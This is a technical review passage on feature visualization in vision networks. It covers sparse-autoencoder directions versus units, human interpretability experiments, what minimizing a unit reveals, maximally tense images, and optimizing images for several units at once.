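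They checked LPIPS against choices people had made in an earlier experiment on units. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, it scored at most 0.71, and it worked best for early layers. They therefore concentrated on an early, 256-unit layer of a ResNet50 trained on small photographs. They grouped the layer's activation vectors into clusters and used the center of each cluster as a direction. These directions scored higher than both the units and directions from a sparse autoencoder. The result was much the same with 128, 256 or 512 clusters.

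Klindt and colleagues also added the activations of every pair of units, after putting them on the same scale. Most sums were less interpretable than the more interpretable unit in the pair, but a sizable fraction were more so. The most interpretable units had the least room to improve.

Two features of the study weaken the case for superposition. Clustering groups images with similar activations, and such images are likely to look alike in an early layer, so the method favors a high index. Klindt and colleagues also found that cluster directions beat units in an untrained network, so the advantage alone can't show that training packed extra features into the layer. Training did change which properties the top images shared, from simple ones such as color toward the class of object.

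### Curve detectors in InceptionV1

*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) gives more specific evidence. Earlier researchers had found a family of units in mixed3b that each respond to curves at a particular orientation, but some orientations were missing. Gorton trained sparse autoencoders on five early layers and tested the resulting features on artificial curves of many orientations and sizes. Some features closely matched the known curve units, while others responded to orientations that no known unit covered.

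Gorton also looked at unit 359 of mixed3b, which responds to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder split it mainly into three features, one for each curve and one that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the double feature was an autoencoder error and trained two more autoencoders with stronger penalties on activity. The double feature became weaker and the two single-curve features became stronger. This supports the idea that the unit mixes two features, but the split depends on the penalty, which the researcher chooses.

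Gorton calls the work "a very early report" and presents examples instead of a systematic comparison. The autoencoder for mixed3b covered only the branch with 5 × 5 filters. Later tests showed that no feature was confined to that branch, and even the most specialized had only about 80% of its positive weight there. Gorton also found that a normalization step in Lucent's copy of InceptionV1 differed from the original, which changed the network's behavior significantly, so images made with the uncorrected copy may not match those from the original.

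A newer analysis questions whether the missing detectors are separate features at all. Suppose a layer represents a curve with orientation $\theta$ by the activation vector $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$. As the orientation changes, the vector moves around a circle. The dot product with a target direction $(\cos\varphi, \sin\varphi)$ is

$$\cos\theta\cos\varphi + \sin\theta\sin\varphi = \cos(\theta - \varphi),$$

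which is largest when $\theta = \varphi$. Every direction in this plane is then a curve detector for some orientation, and a larger dictionary can always fill another gap.

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, found something like this in InceptionV1, though the shape is more complicated than a circle. They trained models that represent each concept by a small block of directions instead of one direction. The known curve units all read from a single continuous structure. In DINOv3, a vision transformer trained without labels, a concept typically needed two to four dimensions.

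On synthetic data with known structures, the method recovered 93% to 97% of the variation in each one, compared with about 53% for a standard sparse autoencoder. If a concept has this form, an image for one direction shows only one version of it, such as a curve at one orientation. A series of images for directions around the circle would show more.

### Tests with people

*Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024; revised March 2026) reports the largest direct comparison of units and dictionary elements. Its three experiments collected 16,835 responses from 481 participants, of whom 392 passed the quality checks. The first two experiments used ResNet50, and the third used VGG16, an older convolutional network.

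They chose 80 units from each network, spread over 43 layers of ResNet50 and 11 layers of VGG16, and paired each with a dictionary element from the same layer. To find each element, they took the 300 photographs that most activated the unit and used CRAFT, the matrix factorization method, to split the layer's activations on those photographs into ten elements. They kept the element that was most often the strongest.

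Each participant saw either units or dictionary elements, but not both. In each trial, nine photographs that strongly activated the target appeared on the right, and nine contrasting photographs appeared on the left. The participant then chose which of two new photographs shared the pattern on the right. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time. Borowski and colleagues had introduced this kind of task in a study of synthetic and natural images.

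In the first experiment, the contrasting photographs barely activated the target, which created a shortcut. If the photographs on the left all showed monkeys, a participant could reject a new photograph of a monkey without working out what the ones on the right had in common. So for the other two experiments, Colin and colleagues chose contrasting photographs from the same ImageNet categories as those on the right, or from broader related categories when there were too few. They dropped one unit because they couldn't find suitable photographs for it.

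| Experiment | Network | Contrasting photographs | Correct with units | Correct with dictionary elements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | ResNet50 | Any category | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| II | ResNet50 | Similar categories | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| III | VGG16 | Similar categories | 77.1% | 81.5% |

Dictionary elements did better in all three experiments, each time by a statistically significant margin. Controlling for category raised their advantage in ResNet50 from 4.7 to 8.9 percentage points, so the shortcut doesn't seem to explain the advantage. However, Colin and colleagues checked the trials by hand and judged that the control had only partly worked.

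The advantage of dictionary elements over units was larger in deeper layers. Accuracy for dictionary elements rose with depth (correlations of 0.35 in ResNet50 and 0.38 in VGG16). For units, the correlations were 0.09 and 0.24, and neither was significant after correction for multiple tests.

An element could be easy to recognize but irrelevant to the network, so Colin and colleagues also estimated how much each target influenced the class scores. They found no significant difference between units and elements in ResNet50, but elements had slightly more influence in VGG16.

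The choice of target also changed which network looked more interpretable. With units, VGG16 scored 0.9 points higher than ResNet50, a difference that was not significant, and VGG16 had also come out ahead in an earlier automated comparison of units. With dictionary elements, ResNet50 scored 3.6 points higher. Colin and colleagues attribute this to greater superposition in ResNet50, which would make its units a misleading guide to the whole network.

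To test this explanation, they measured how closely each dictionary element $d$ lined up with a single unit:

$$\frac{\sqrt{C} - \lVert d \rVert_1 / \lVert d \rVert_2}{\sqrt{C} - 1},$$

where $C$ is the number of channels, $\lVert d \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute entries and $\lVert d \rVert_2$ is the vector's ordinary length. With four channels, (1, 0, 0, 0) scores 1, (1, 1, 0, 0) scores 0.59 and (1, 1, 1, 1) scores 0. The average was 0.40 for ResNet50 and 0.45 for VGG16, so ResNet50's elements were spread over more units. This fits the explanation, but a simple rotation of the axes would lower the score too.

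The experiments show that a dictionary can find a more recognizable direction near a typical unit. They don't show how people would rate all the elements of a dictionary trained on a whole layer, because Colin and colleagues made a small dictionary for each unit and kept its dominant element. Participants also saw only photographs, so the results don't directly show that dictionary elements give better optimized images.

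### A different test for vision transformers

In May 2026, several of the same researchers reported a further problem with the task in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues). They replaced the strongly activating photographs with ones from the middle of the ranking, which carry almost no information about the target. Participants should have dropped to 50%, but they still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer. An earlier study had scored the same networks at 83% and 80%. Those scores are about 23 points above the new baseline for ResNet-50 and 26 points above it for the transformer, so the transformer is ahead by this measure.

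This makes the comparison between ResNet50 and VGG16 less reliable, because their 3.6-point difference is smaller than the gap between these two baselines. The comparison of units with dictionary elements within ResNet50 is more reliable, because the difference is larger and the network is the same. But nobody has measured whether units and elements have the same baseline.

In the 2026 study, participants saw an optimized image of a feature, nine photographs that activated it and heatmaps of where it was active. Some then clicked where they expected the feature to appear in a new photograph, and others described the feature in words. Both tasks were new, and neither involved choosing between photographs. The features came from sparse autoencoders trained on the final representations of six vision transformers. The analysis covered about 13,400 responses from 377 participants.

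On the clicking task, where chance is 50, a transformer trained on labeled images scored 86. Four foundation models of the same size, trained with captions or on images alone, scored lower: 79.7 for CLIP, 79.6 for DINOv3, 71.4 for SigLIP and 71 for DINOv2. Descriptions of their features were also less accurate, and participants agreed less with one another. Yet participants were most confident about DINOv2's features, so people can find a feature clear even when they misunderstand it.

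The scores did not correlate significantly with how well the models classified or segmented images. The best predictor was how tightly a feature's activity was concentrated in one part of the image, which had a correlation of 0.91 with the clicking score, though across only six models. The study didn't test units, so its results don't show whether the autoencoders helped. They show that features from a sparse autoencoder can still be hard to interpret, even with an optimized image and photographs side by side.

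### The case for units

The best argument for units is that they come with the network. Anyone who downloads InceptionV1 can optimize an image for unit 143 of mixed4a and compare it with other people's results. A dictionary has to be trained, and its elements depend on the training data, the number of elements and the penalty on activity, so people who make different choices may get different features. Gorton trained on 5 billion activation vectors and used different penalties and dictionary sizes for different layers.

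Units also connect directly to the weights, because a unit's filter shows which channels in the previous layer excite it and which inhibit it. Before ReLU, any direction has such a filter too, because a weighted sum of filters is another filter. This is no longer true after ReLU. If two units have pre-ReLU values of 1 and −1, their outputs sum to 1, but a single unit with the combined filter would output 0. A picture of a dictionary element is therefore harder to connect to the computation that produces it.

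Researchers can also change a unit directly, for example by setting it to zero, to see how the output changes. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) uses such experiments to study how classifiers recognize scenes and how image generators place objects in context. Suppressing a dictionary element is also possible, but it usually changes many channels at once. The units account for all of the layer's activity, while dictionary elements reproduce it only approximately, so a complete set of element images can still miss something.

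These advantages make units a sensible place to start in a layer with ReLU, even though dictionary elements do better in tests with people. If varied images of a unit show unrelated things, like the cats, foxes and cars of mixed4e unit 55, the next step is to look for dictionary elements that separate them.

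## What does minimizing a unit show?

Every direction $v$ in activation space has an opposite, $-v$, and researchers can optimize an image for that too. For a single unit, this means finding the image that makes its pre-ReLU value $u$ as low as possible:

$$\mathbf{x}_{\min} = \arg\max_{\mathbf{x}} \big[ -u(\mathbf{x}) - R(\mathbf{x}) \big].$$

The objective has to use the unit's value before ReLU. After ReLU, the lowest possible value is 0, and any image that doesn't activate the unit reaches it. A dictionary element with no negative weights has the same problem in a layer read after ReLU, because $h \cdot v$ can't fall below 0.

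In a ReLU network, a unit usually outputs zero for its minimum image, as it does for any other image that doesn't activate it. Because the output is the same for all these images, the minimum image is usually not a second thing that the unit detects.

### A unit with one excitatory and one inhibitory input

Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*, imagine a banana detector that must not respond to a duck's bill. Suppose this unit has two inputs from the previous layer, each between 0 and 1. One, $e$, responds to curved yellow shapes, and the other, $i$, responds to feathers:

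$$u = 2e - 3i + 0.5 .$$

| Image | $e$ | $i$ | $u$ | After ReLU | After GELU | After leaky ReLU (slope 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.5 |
| Banana | 1 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.48 | 2.5 |
| Duck | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.15 | −0.05 |
| Faint feathers | 0 | 0.5 | −1 | 0 | −0.16 | −0.1 |
| Feathers | 0 | 1 | −2.5 | 0 | −0.02 | −0.25 |

Maximizing the unit $u$ produces an image of a banana, and minimizing it produces an image of feathers with nothing yellow. The banana image contains no feathers, but neither do most images, so you can't tell from it that feathers affect $u$.

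With ReLU, the unit outputs 0 for the duck, the faint feathers and the full feathers, so the next layer doesn't receive the value of −2.5. That value is how much excitation the feathers could cancel if something yellow were also present. The inhibitory weight matters most for the duck, because without it the output would be 2.5 instead of 0.

Hamblin and colleagues also argue that a network doesn't learn negative weights to produce large negative values, since ReLU sets those values to zero. Even so, slightly more than half of all weights were negative in the ImageNet networks they examined.

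### When negative values reach later layers

Other activation functions let some negative values through. A leaky ReLU preserves their order, so the feathers still give the lowest output in the table. GELU's output falls to about −0.17 when $u$ is near −0.75, then rises back toward zero as $u$ decreases further, so the duck produces a more negative output than the feathers even though its $u$ is higher. SiLU, a similar function, has its lowest output of about −0.28 near $u = -1.28$.

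For a GELU unit, minimizing the value before the function, $u$, can give a different image from minimizing the value after it. Minimizing $u$ shows what suppresses the unit most strongly, although the unit's output is then close to zero. If the output is minimized instead, the result is an image that keeps $u$ near −0.75, where the output is most negative but still small compared with the unit's positive outputs.

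Negative values matter more where no such function is applied. In a transformer's residual stream, the running total to which each block adds its output, a value of −5 along some direction can affect later layers differently from −1. The sign of a direction is also arbitrary, because reversing the direction and all the weights that write to it or read from it leaves the network's outputs unchanged. Either end could therefore represent a feature, so it makes sense to visualize both.

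Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, point out a related problem with leaky ReLU and with tanh, which squeezes values between −1 and 1. A network with these functions could use negative values for the presence of a pattern and positive values for its absence, and the maximum and minimum images would then swap roles.

In ordinary ResNets, negative outputs from some convolutions can affect later layers. Each block adds its last convolution's output to the block's input before applying ReLU, so an output of −2 can reduce an input of 5 to 3, and the next layer receives the 3.

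### Is the minimum the opposite of the maximum?

Among images with the same Euclidean norm, the one that maximizes a first-layer unit is proportional to the unit's weights $w$, so the one that minimizes it is proportional to $-w$. If gray counts as zero, the minimum image is the maximum image with its colors reversed, so it adds no information.

Photographs show a similar pattern. In the first layer of InceptionV1, Hamblin and colleagues found that the image crops that produced a unit's lowest values looked roughly like color-reversed versions of those that produced its highest. For example, a unit that responded most strongly to orange above black was suppressed most by black above orange.

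Some units a few layers later also have clear opposites. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied how the curve detectors in mixed3b connect to simpler curve detectors in an earlier layer. All along the curve, the weights are positive where the simpler detector has a similar orientation and negative where it has the opposite one. Hamblin and colleagues found a pattern consistent with these weights in photographs. For unit 379 of mixed3b, one of these detectors, the crops with the lowest values contained curves facing the other way.

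In deeper layers the pairing looked arbitrary to them, so they ran an experiment with 48 people. They chose 15 directions from each of three layers of InceptionV1 (the first layer, mixed4a and mixed5a), using the centers of clusters of activation vectors. Participants saw six crops that strongly activated a direction, then tried to pick which of nine new crops would activate it most and which would activate it least. Participants could identify the most activating crop in all three layers, but they were significantly better at identifying the least activating crop in the first layer than in the other two.

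This shows that people can't easily predict what suppresses a deep unit from what excites it. The suppressors may still be meaningful, because participants never saw a set of low-activation crops and had no chance to work out what those had in common.

### Negative activations in CLIP

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) examined what the images that gave low values had in common. It found that negative pre-ReLU values in the last convolutional layer of CLIP's image network were often interpretable.

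*Feature Visualization* had already noted that optimization typically produces one image with an extremely positive activation and, at best, one with a very negative activation, whereas a search through photographs can cover everything in between. Goh and colleagues plotted that whole range by dividing it into equal intervals, from the most negative activation to the most positive, and sampling a fixed number of images from each. They had to check millions of images to fill the outermost intervals. A person then sorted the images into categories without knowing their activations.

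One unit responds to Donald Trump in photographs, drawings and text. Over 90% of the images that activated it more than 30 standard deviations above zero were related to him. The images with the most negative activations included musicians such as Eminem, video games, civil rights activists and rainbow flags. A unit for mental illness had its most negative activations for exercise, sports and music events.

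The category of Black and gay rights contained only four images for the Trump unit, so the researchers tested the unit on new ones. They took the top ten image search results for "black rights" and for "gay rights" without looking at the activations. Most of these images gave values about 3 to 6 standard deviations below zero. Specific symbols, such as rainbow flags and photographs of Martin Luther King Jr., lowered the activation more than general ones such as raised fists. This is better evidence than the original plot because the researchers made their prediction before measuring the new images.

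Goh and colleagues describe the suppressors as opposites "in a very abstract way". Sports may be a plausible opposite of mental illness, but other cases are less convincing. For a unit that responds most strongly to the word "Ghana", many of the images with the most negative activations showed military vehicles and handguns. The researchers wondered whether this was because Ghana is more peaceful than most African countries. With hindsight, almost any two things can be seen as opposites in some sense. Participants in the InceptionV1 experiment had to predict the suppressor, which is harder, so the two results don't conflict. The networks also differ, and CLIP's training on captions may give it more abstract contrasts.

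The plots show what share of the images at a given activation belong to a category, but not what share of the category's images reach that activation. Most sports photographs could have activations near zero even if most images at the negative end show sports.

### Suppression or absence?

A minimum image may show a pattern that suppresses the unit, or only the absence of the pattern the unit prefers. The simplest way to tell is to compare the unit's value on that image with its value on a blank image. The banana detector has a value of 0.5 on a blank image, so a minimum of 0.5 would mean that nothing suppresses the unit, while a minimum of −2.5 means that something does.

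Hesse and colleagues illustrate the difference with a small network that computes two outputs from detectors of leftward and rightward motion. The first output subtracts leftward motion from rightward motion, as some neurons in flies do, and the second averages the two. The patch with the highest value for the first output shows only rightward motion. The patch with the lowest value shows leftward motion, which reveals the other half of the computation. The second output has no suppressor because its lowest value is 0.

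The other possibility is that the minimum image is merely the reverse of the maximum image. One can also check this easily, by reversing the colors of the maximum image and running it through the network. If the unit's value is about as low as it is for the minimum image, the minimum image probably adds little information.

A stronger test is to put the suspected suppressor into an image that already excites the unit. Hesse and colleagues did this in the last layers of three ImageNet classifiers. For each unit, they took the 100 images that activated it most and pasted a 48 × 48 pixel patch into a random corner of each. The patches came from real photographs, not from optimization. The table gives the average activation.

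| Network | No patch | Random patch | Least activating patch | Most activating patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 0.94 | 3.88 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.24 | −0.17 |

The least activating patches lowered the activation far more than random ones in the two convolutional networks, and somewhat more in the transformer. The difference was statistically significant for all 512 channels in VGG19, 2,036 of 2,048 in ResNet-50 and 615 of 768 dimensions in ViT-B/16. In ResNet-50, the effect was large in the first and last of the four stages and smaller in the middle two.

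For the convolutional networks, part of this drop comes from averaging the activation over positions. A patch with very negative values at its own location lowers the average even if the response to the rest of the image stays the same. In ResNet-50's 7 × 7 grid, reducing the values at four positions by 1.8 each would account for the whole drop from 0.18 to 0.03. The experiment therefore shows that the patches keep their negative effect in a new image, but not necessarily that they cancel excitation from the rest of that image.

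Hesse and colleagues also measured the effect on ResNet-50's predictions, which is a better test of whether suppression matters to the network. For each correctly classified image, they found the most important channel and pasted its eight least activating patches along the image's border. The predicted class changed in 84% of cases, compared with 8% for random patches. But a patch showing part of another animal can also add evidence for that animal. When they allowed the patches only to lower activations, the rates fell to 8.2% for the least activating patches and 3.5% for random ones. Suppression alone changes some predictions, but most of the original effect came from raised activations.

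Hesse and colleagues often found that the suppressors were parts of closely related classes. One channel that was important for recognizing border collies had its lowest values on patches of Leonbergers, another breed of dog, which would help the network separate similar breeds. However, they chose three of eight candidate patches by hand to make each example clear. For two channels they also published all eight, and these showed several unrelated things. A minimum image can therefore mix suppressors, just as a maximum image can mix the things that excite a polysemantic unit.

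### Maximally tense images

In the banana example, the duck shows the purpose of the inhibitory weight better than the feathers do. Hamblin and colleagues use "maximally tense" for images, like the duck, that strongly excite and strongly inhibit a unit at the same time.

To find them, they estimate how much each activation in an earlier layer adds to or subtracts from the unit's value. If $h$ holds the earlier layer's activations, the contributions are

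$$S = \nabla_h u \odot h, \qquad E^+ = \sum_j \max(0, S_j), \qquad E^- = \sum_j \max(0, -S_j),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. For the duck, $S = (2, -3)$, so the excitation $E^+$ is 2 and the inhibition $E^-$ is 3. Their difference, −1, is lower than the true value of −0.5 because the calculation leaves out the bias of 0.5.

The method requires $E^+ - E^-$ to track the real activation. Hamblin and colleagues checked this with 20 random class logits in several networks. The correlation was close to perfect for contributions calculated in most hidden layers. It was much weaker for pixels and very early layers, and in networks with batch normalization, a step that rescales activations.

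They searched ImageNet for images with the largest total, $E^+ + E^-$, among those that left the unit slightly below zero, rather than optimizing an image for tension directly. For each photograph, they then optimized two images using the dot-times-cosine objective in the earlier layer, one toward the positive contributions and one toward the negative ones. This separates what excites the unit in the photograph from what inhibits it. In a check on 20 random units in each of five InceptionV1 layers, the two kinds of image raised and lowered the unit's activation as intended.

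For curve unit 379, some tense photographs had a curve of the preferred orientation in one place and an opposing curve in another, which made them easy to understand. In others, the excitation and inhibition came from different channels at the same position, and it was harder to see what was responsible for each.

A minimum image can mislead, as it does for unit 9 of mixed3b. The image suggests that smooth, low-frequency patterns inhibit the unit, but a large negative response to them serves no purpose. Hamblin and colleagues mapped how 10,000 images excite or inhibit the unit. In regions of the map where smooth patterns occurred together with exciting ones, the inhibition kept the response moderate.

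They argue that without negative weights, a unit would respond to its tense images by mistake. One could test this by setting the negative weights to zero and running the same images again.

The main difficulty is superposition. If features share channels, an unrelated feature can accidentally excite a unit, and the network may use negative weights to cancel that excitation. To demonstrate this, Hamblin and colleagues trained small networks to compute the absolute values of six inputs. With 12 hidden units, each input excited only its own output. With fewer hidden units, inputs both excited and inhibited unrelated outputs.

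Some inhibition is necessary even without superposition. For example, a network can compute "exactly one of $a$ and $b$" from inputs of 0 or 1 as

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(a + b) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 1).$$

When both inputs are 1, the first term adds 2 and the second subtracts 2. We can't tell this useful cancellation from accidental cancellation by calculating $E^+$ and $E^-$.

In InceptionV1, accidental cancellation seems to become more common with depth. Hamblin and colleagues counted the distinct images selected for 20 random units in each layer. The images that activated the units most were nearly all different in every layer. The images with the largest contributions overlapped much more in deep layers, where some were among the top 100 for at least 15 of the 20 units. Those images typically showed one clear subject, such as a dog's face or an emergency vehicle. Tense images are therefore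 most useful in early layers. In deep layers, whether an image is also tense for many other units is worth checking.

### Least exciting images for neurons in the brain

Neuroscientists have recently started to make minimum images too. Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, recorded from neurons in macaque V1, the first cortical area to process vision, and V4, an intermediate visual area. They trained networks to predict each neuron's firing rate from an image. They used these models to optimize images to excite each neuron as much or as little as possible, and to search 1.2 million photographs for the most and least activating ones. All the images had the same overall contrast, so an image couldn't rank as least exciting just because it was faint.

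Many of these neurons fire steadily even when the screen is gray, so a drop in firing can carry information. They resemble a ReLU unit with a large positive bias, which can signal suppression until its output reaches zero. Other neurons are almost silent at rest and respond strongly to only a few images. Karantzas and colleagues limited most of their analysis of minimum images to the first group.

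For that group, they also searched 200,000 computer-rendered scenes of textured objects and compared the scenes they found using a model of human similarity judgments. The least activating scenes resembled one another significantly more than they resembled random scenes for all 168 V4 neurons and for 281 of the 315 V1 neurons. Overall, the least activating scenes were about as distinct from random scenes as the most activating ones were, so they had more in common than the absence of the preferred pattern.

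The researchers also simulated two textbook kinds of V1 cell. A simple cell takes a weighted sum of the image, much as a first-layer unit does, and its least activating images had the preferred orientation with light and dark shifted. A complex cell combines responses to several such shifts, and its least activating images had nothing in common. The real V1 neurons matched neither kind, because their least activating images differed from the most activating ones in orientation, texture and pattern spacing, as well as in the position of light and dark.

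Most of these results come from the models, but the recordings support them. Among test images that the monkeys had seen, those with the lowest predicted response generally brought the steadily firing neurons below their resting rate. For the nearly silent neurons, the predicted minimum was little better than a random choice, because their firing could hardly drop below its resting rate.

Similarity to both extremes also predicted responses to other images. For steadily firing neurons in V4, the most and least activating images together explained an average of 23% of the variation in predicted responses, compared with 4% for random images. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026), which describes monkey neurons in words, uses both extremes for this reason. According to the paper, the most activating images alone would capture only half of the axis along which such neurons respond.

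Karantzas and colleagues found no consistent relation between what excited a neuron and what suppressed it, and they note that Gondur and colleagues concluded the same about V4 in 2025. The images that suppressed one neuron often strongly excited another, so the features that suppress neurons seem to come from the same set that excites neurons in the area. Karantzas and colleagues haven't yet measured how the exciting and suppressing images differ in color, shape or texture, so a less obvious relation remains possible.

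## What do two units look like when maximized together?

To see how two units interact, researchers can add their objectives and optimize one image for the total. For channels $i$ and $j$ of the same layer, the sum is

$$J = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{x,y} a_{x,y,i} + \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{x,y} a_{x,y,j} = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{x,y} h_{x,y} \cdot (e_i + e_j),$$

where $e_i$ has a 1 for channel $i$ and zeros for the rest. This is the direction objective for $e_i + e_j$, which lies halfway between the two axes, at 45 degrees to each. With weights, the target becomes $w_1 e_i + w_2 e_j$.

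Units from different layers have no such direction, because their activation vectors belong to different spaces. A mixed4b unit is a function of mixed4a's activations, but that function includes further ReLUs, so the direction of its gradient changes with the image.

Maximizing the sum of two units' activations doesn't specify how their patterns should combine. Suppose a layer has two positions. One unit could reach 10 at the left position and the other 10 at the right, both could reach 5 at both positions, or one could reach 10 at both positions while the other stays at 0. In all three cases, the sum averaged over positions is 10. The result can therefore be two patterns side by side, a blend, or one unit's pattern alone. The dot-times-cosine objective, computed at each position, would favor the blend.

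### The black-and-white mosaic

In the best-known example, from *Feature Visualization*, Olah and colleagues added a unit for black-and-white images to a unit for mosaics, and the optimized image was a black-and-white mosaic. They compared this to arithmetic with word embeddings, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a vector close to "queen".

These two units are unusually easy to combine, because an image can be colorless and still be covered in tiles. When two units respond to different shapes in the same place, the image has to accommodate both shapes.

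In a sample run with the Lucid library, optimizing one image for two units produced a lower total activation than optimizing a separate image for each. Unit 111 of mixed4b, labeled "large fluffy" in the code, reached 791 on its own after 512 steps, and unit 476 of mixed4a, labeled "art", reached 1,147. The image optimized for their sum reached 1,273, compared with 1,938 for the two separate images combined, so the two objectives conflicted.

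This is only one run, and scores vary. The art unit reached 1,281 in another run with similar settings, but the shortfall of 665 is about five times the difference between the two runs. Part of the shortfall may come from the number of steps, since a compromise between two units could take longer to find than an image for one.

The total also doesn't show how much each unit contributed. If neither exceeded its score when maximized separately, the art unit scored between 482 and 1,147 and the fluffy unit between 126 and 791. At the top of the art unit's range, the picture would be almost entirely art. Recording the two activations separately would show each unit's share with almost no extra work.

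### Putting units on the same scale

A unit with larger activations has a larger gradient, so it tends to dominate the sum. Suppose an image has two pixels, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and a fixed length of 1. A stripe unit responds with $10x_1$ and a dot unit with $x_2$. The sum $10x_1 + x_2$ is highest at about (0.995, 0.100), where the stripe unit is at 99.5% of its maximum and the dot unit at 10%.

In a ReLU network this advantage can be meaningless. Dividing the stripe unit's weights by ten and multiplying the next layer's weights on it by ten leaves the network's output unchanged, but it would change the image optimized for the sum.

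One remedy is to divide each activation by $a^*$, the value the unit reaches when optimized alone:

$$J = \frac{a_1}{a_1^*} + \frac{a_2}{a_2^*} .$$

In the example this gives $x_1 + x_2$, which is highest at (0.707, 0.707), with both units at 71% of their maximum. Hamblin, Alvarez and Konkle (2024) normalized pairs of InceptionV1 units this way in *Optimizing For Possible Feature Combinations in Discriminative Vision Models*. In the Lucid run, this normalization would give the fluffy unit 1.45 times the weight of the art unit. The separate runs should use the same regularizer and random transformations as the joint run.

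Even on equal scales, one unit may be easier to activate than the other. If "bell pepper" is easier than "candle", the final image can be all bell pepper with no candles. A penalty on the difference between the two activations discourages this:

$$J = a_1 + a_2 - \gamma\,|a_1 - a_2| .$$

At $\gamma = 1$, this score equals twice the smaller activation. Activations of 12 and 2 score 4, while 6 and 6 score 12. The plain sum is higher for the uneven pair, at 14 versus 12.

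With this penalty and an image generator as the prior, pairs of ImageNet classes combine in several ways. Adding "goldfish" to "brambling", a kind of finch, gave a red brambling, which took its color from the goldfish. "Dining table" and "brambling" gave a bird sitting on a table. "American lobster" and "candles" gave people eating lobster instead of a lobster on fire, an association that the lobster class's own image might not show. However, these scenes may look plausible partly because of the generator.

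### Interpolating between two units

A single sum gives one compromise. To see how the image changes as the balance shifts, one can optimize a batch of $N$ images with different weights. For image $b$, counting from 0, let $t_b = b/(N-1)$. The objective for the whole batch is

$$J = \sum_{b=0}^{N-1} \big[ (1 - t_b)\,J_1(\mathbf{x}_b) + t_b\,J_2(\mathbf{x}_b) \big] .$$

The weights run from (1, 0) for the first image to (0, 1) for the last. Each image appears in only one term of the sum, so optimizing the batch is the same as doing $N$ separate runs. Lucid and Lucent both provide this objective as `channel_interpolate`.

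Lucid's example uses five images and two units of mixed4a, 476 and 460, which reached 1,281 and 1,673 when maximized separately. The table shows what each image would score if it activated only one of the units and left the other at zero.

| Image | Weight on unit 476 | Weight on unit 460 | Score from 476 alone | Score from 460 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1,281 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 961 | 418 |
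| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 641 | 836 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 320 | 1,254 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1,673 |

Choosing the better unit for every image would give a total of 6,005. The actual total after 512 steps was 5,701, so the score is no evidence that the middle images satisfied both units. In the second image, however, the art pattern of unit 476 had begun to include round ovals. The table also shows the effect of scale, since unit 460 has the advantage in the middle image despite equal weights.

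### Lining up the images

The images in such a series are hard to compare because each run starts from different noise. Even five images for the same unit have different layouts. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* (2018) points out that landmarks such as eyes move from one frame to the next and obscure the small differences caused by the weights.

Its solution is to build every image from two components, one unique to that image and one common to the whole batch:

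$$P^b = \sigma\big(P^b_{\text{unique}} + P_{\text{shared}}\big) .$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ maps each number into the range from 0 to 1, so it can serve as a color value. The shared component usually has a lower resolution. It receives the sum of all the images' gradients, so it tends to develop a layout that suits the whole batch. Each unique component then adds its own details.

This makes the optimizer more likely to reach a solution in which the images line up, without changing the objective or ruling out any set of images. The unique components have full resolution, so they could produce any set of images on their own. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* illustrates this with two numbers, $x$ and $y$, that each minimize $(z^2 - 1)^2$. This function has two equally good minima, at 1 and −1, so separate runs from random starts are as likely to end with opposite signs as with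 the same sign.

Suppose $x$ starts at 0.5 and $y$ at −0.1. When they are optimized separately, $x$ moves to 1 and $y$ to −1. Now let each be the sum of its own component and a shared component. At the start, the slope pushes $x$ upward with strength 1.5 and $y$ downward with strength of about 0.4. The shared component follows the stronger push and carries $y$ across zero, so both end at 1.

Lucid's full example has six images of 128 × 128 pixels. Each has its own full-resolution component, and all six share components on grids of 64 × 64, 32 × 32, 16 × 16 and 8 × 8. Two additional coarse components change gradually from one end of the batch to the other. The total score was 7,414 with the full mixture and 363 with only a shared 8 × 8 grid. The coarse components can determine the layout, but finer detail is needed to activate the units strongly.

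In one of these series, a yellow swirl in the top left corner gradually turned into an eye. The shared components encourage the optimizer to put something in the same place in every image. This makes the change easy to follow, but it also means the change isn't evidence that the network treats swirls and eyes as related.

Another remedy is to penalize differences between the images' activations in a chosen layer:

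$$J_{\text{aligned}} = J - \lambda \sum_{b < c} \frac{\lVert A(\mathbf{x}_b) - A(\mathbf{x}_c) \rVert^2}{r^{\,c-b}} ,$$

where $A$ is the layer's block of activations and $r$ makes the penalty weaker for images that are further apart in the series. Lucid's example applies this to mixed3b and mixed4a, with $\lambda = 0.1$ and $r = 5$. It comes with a warning that the images no longer optimize strictly the same objective, because neighbors influence one another.

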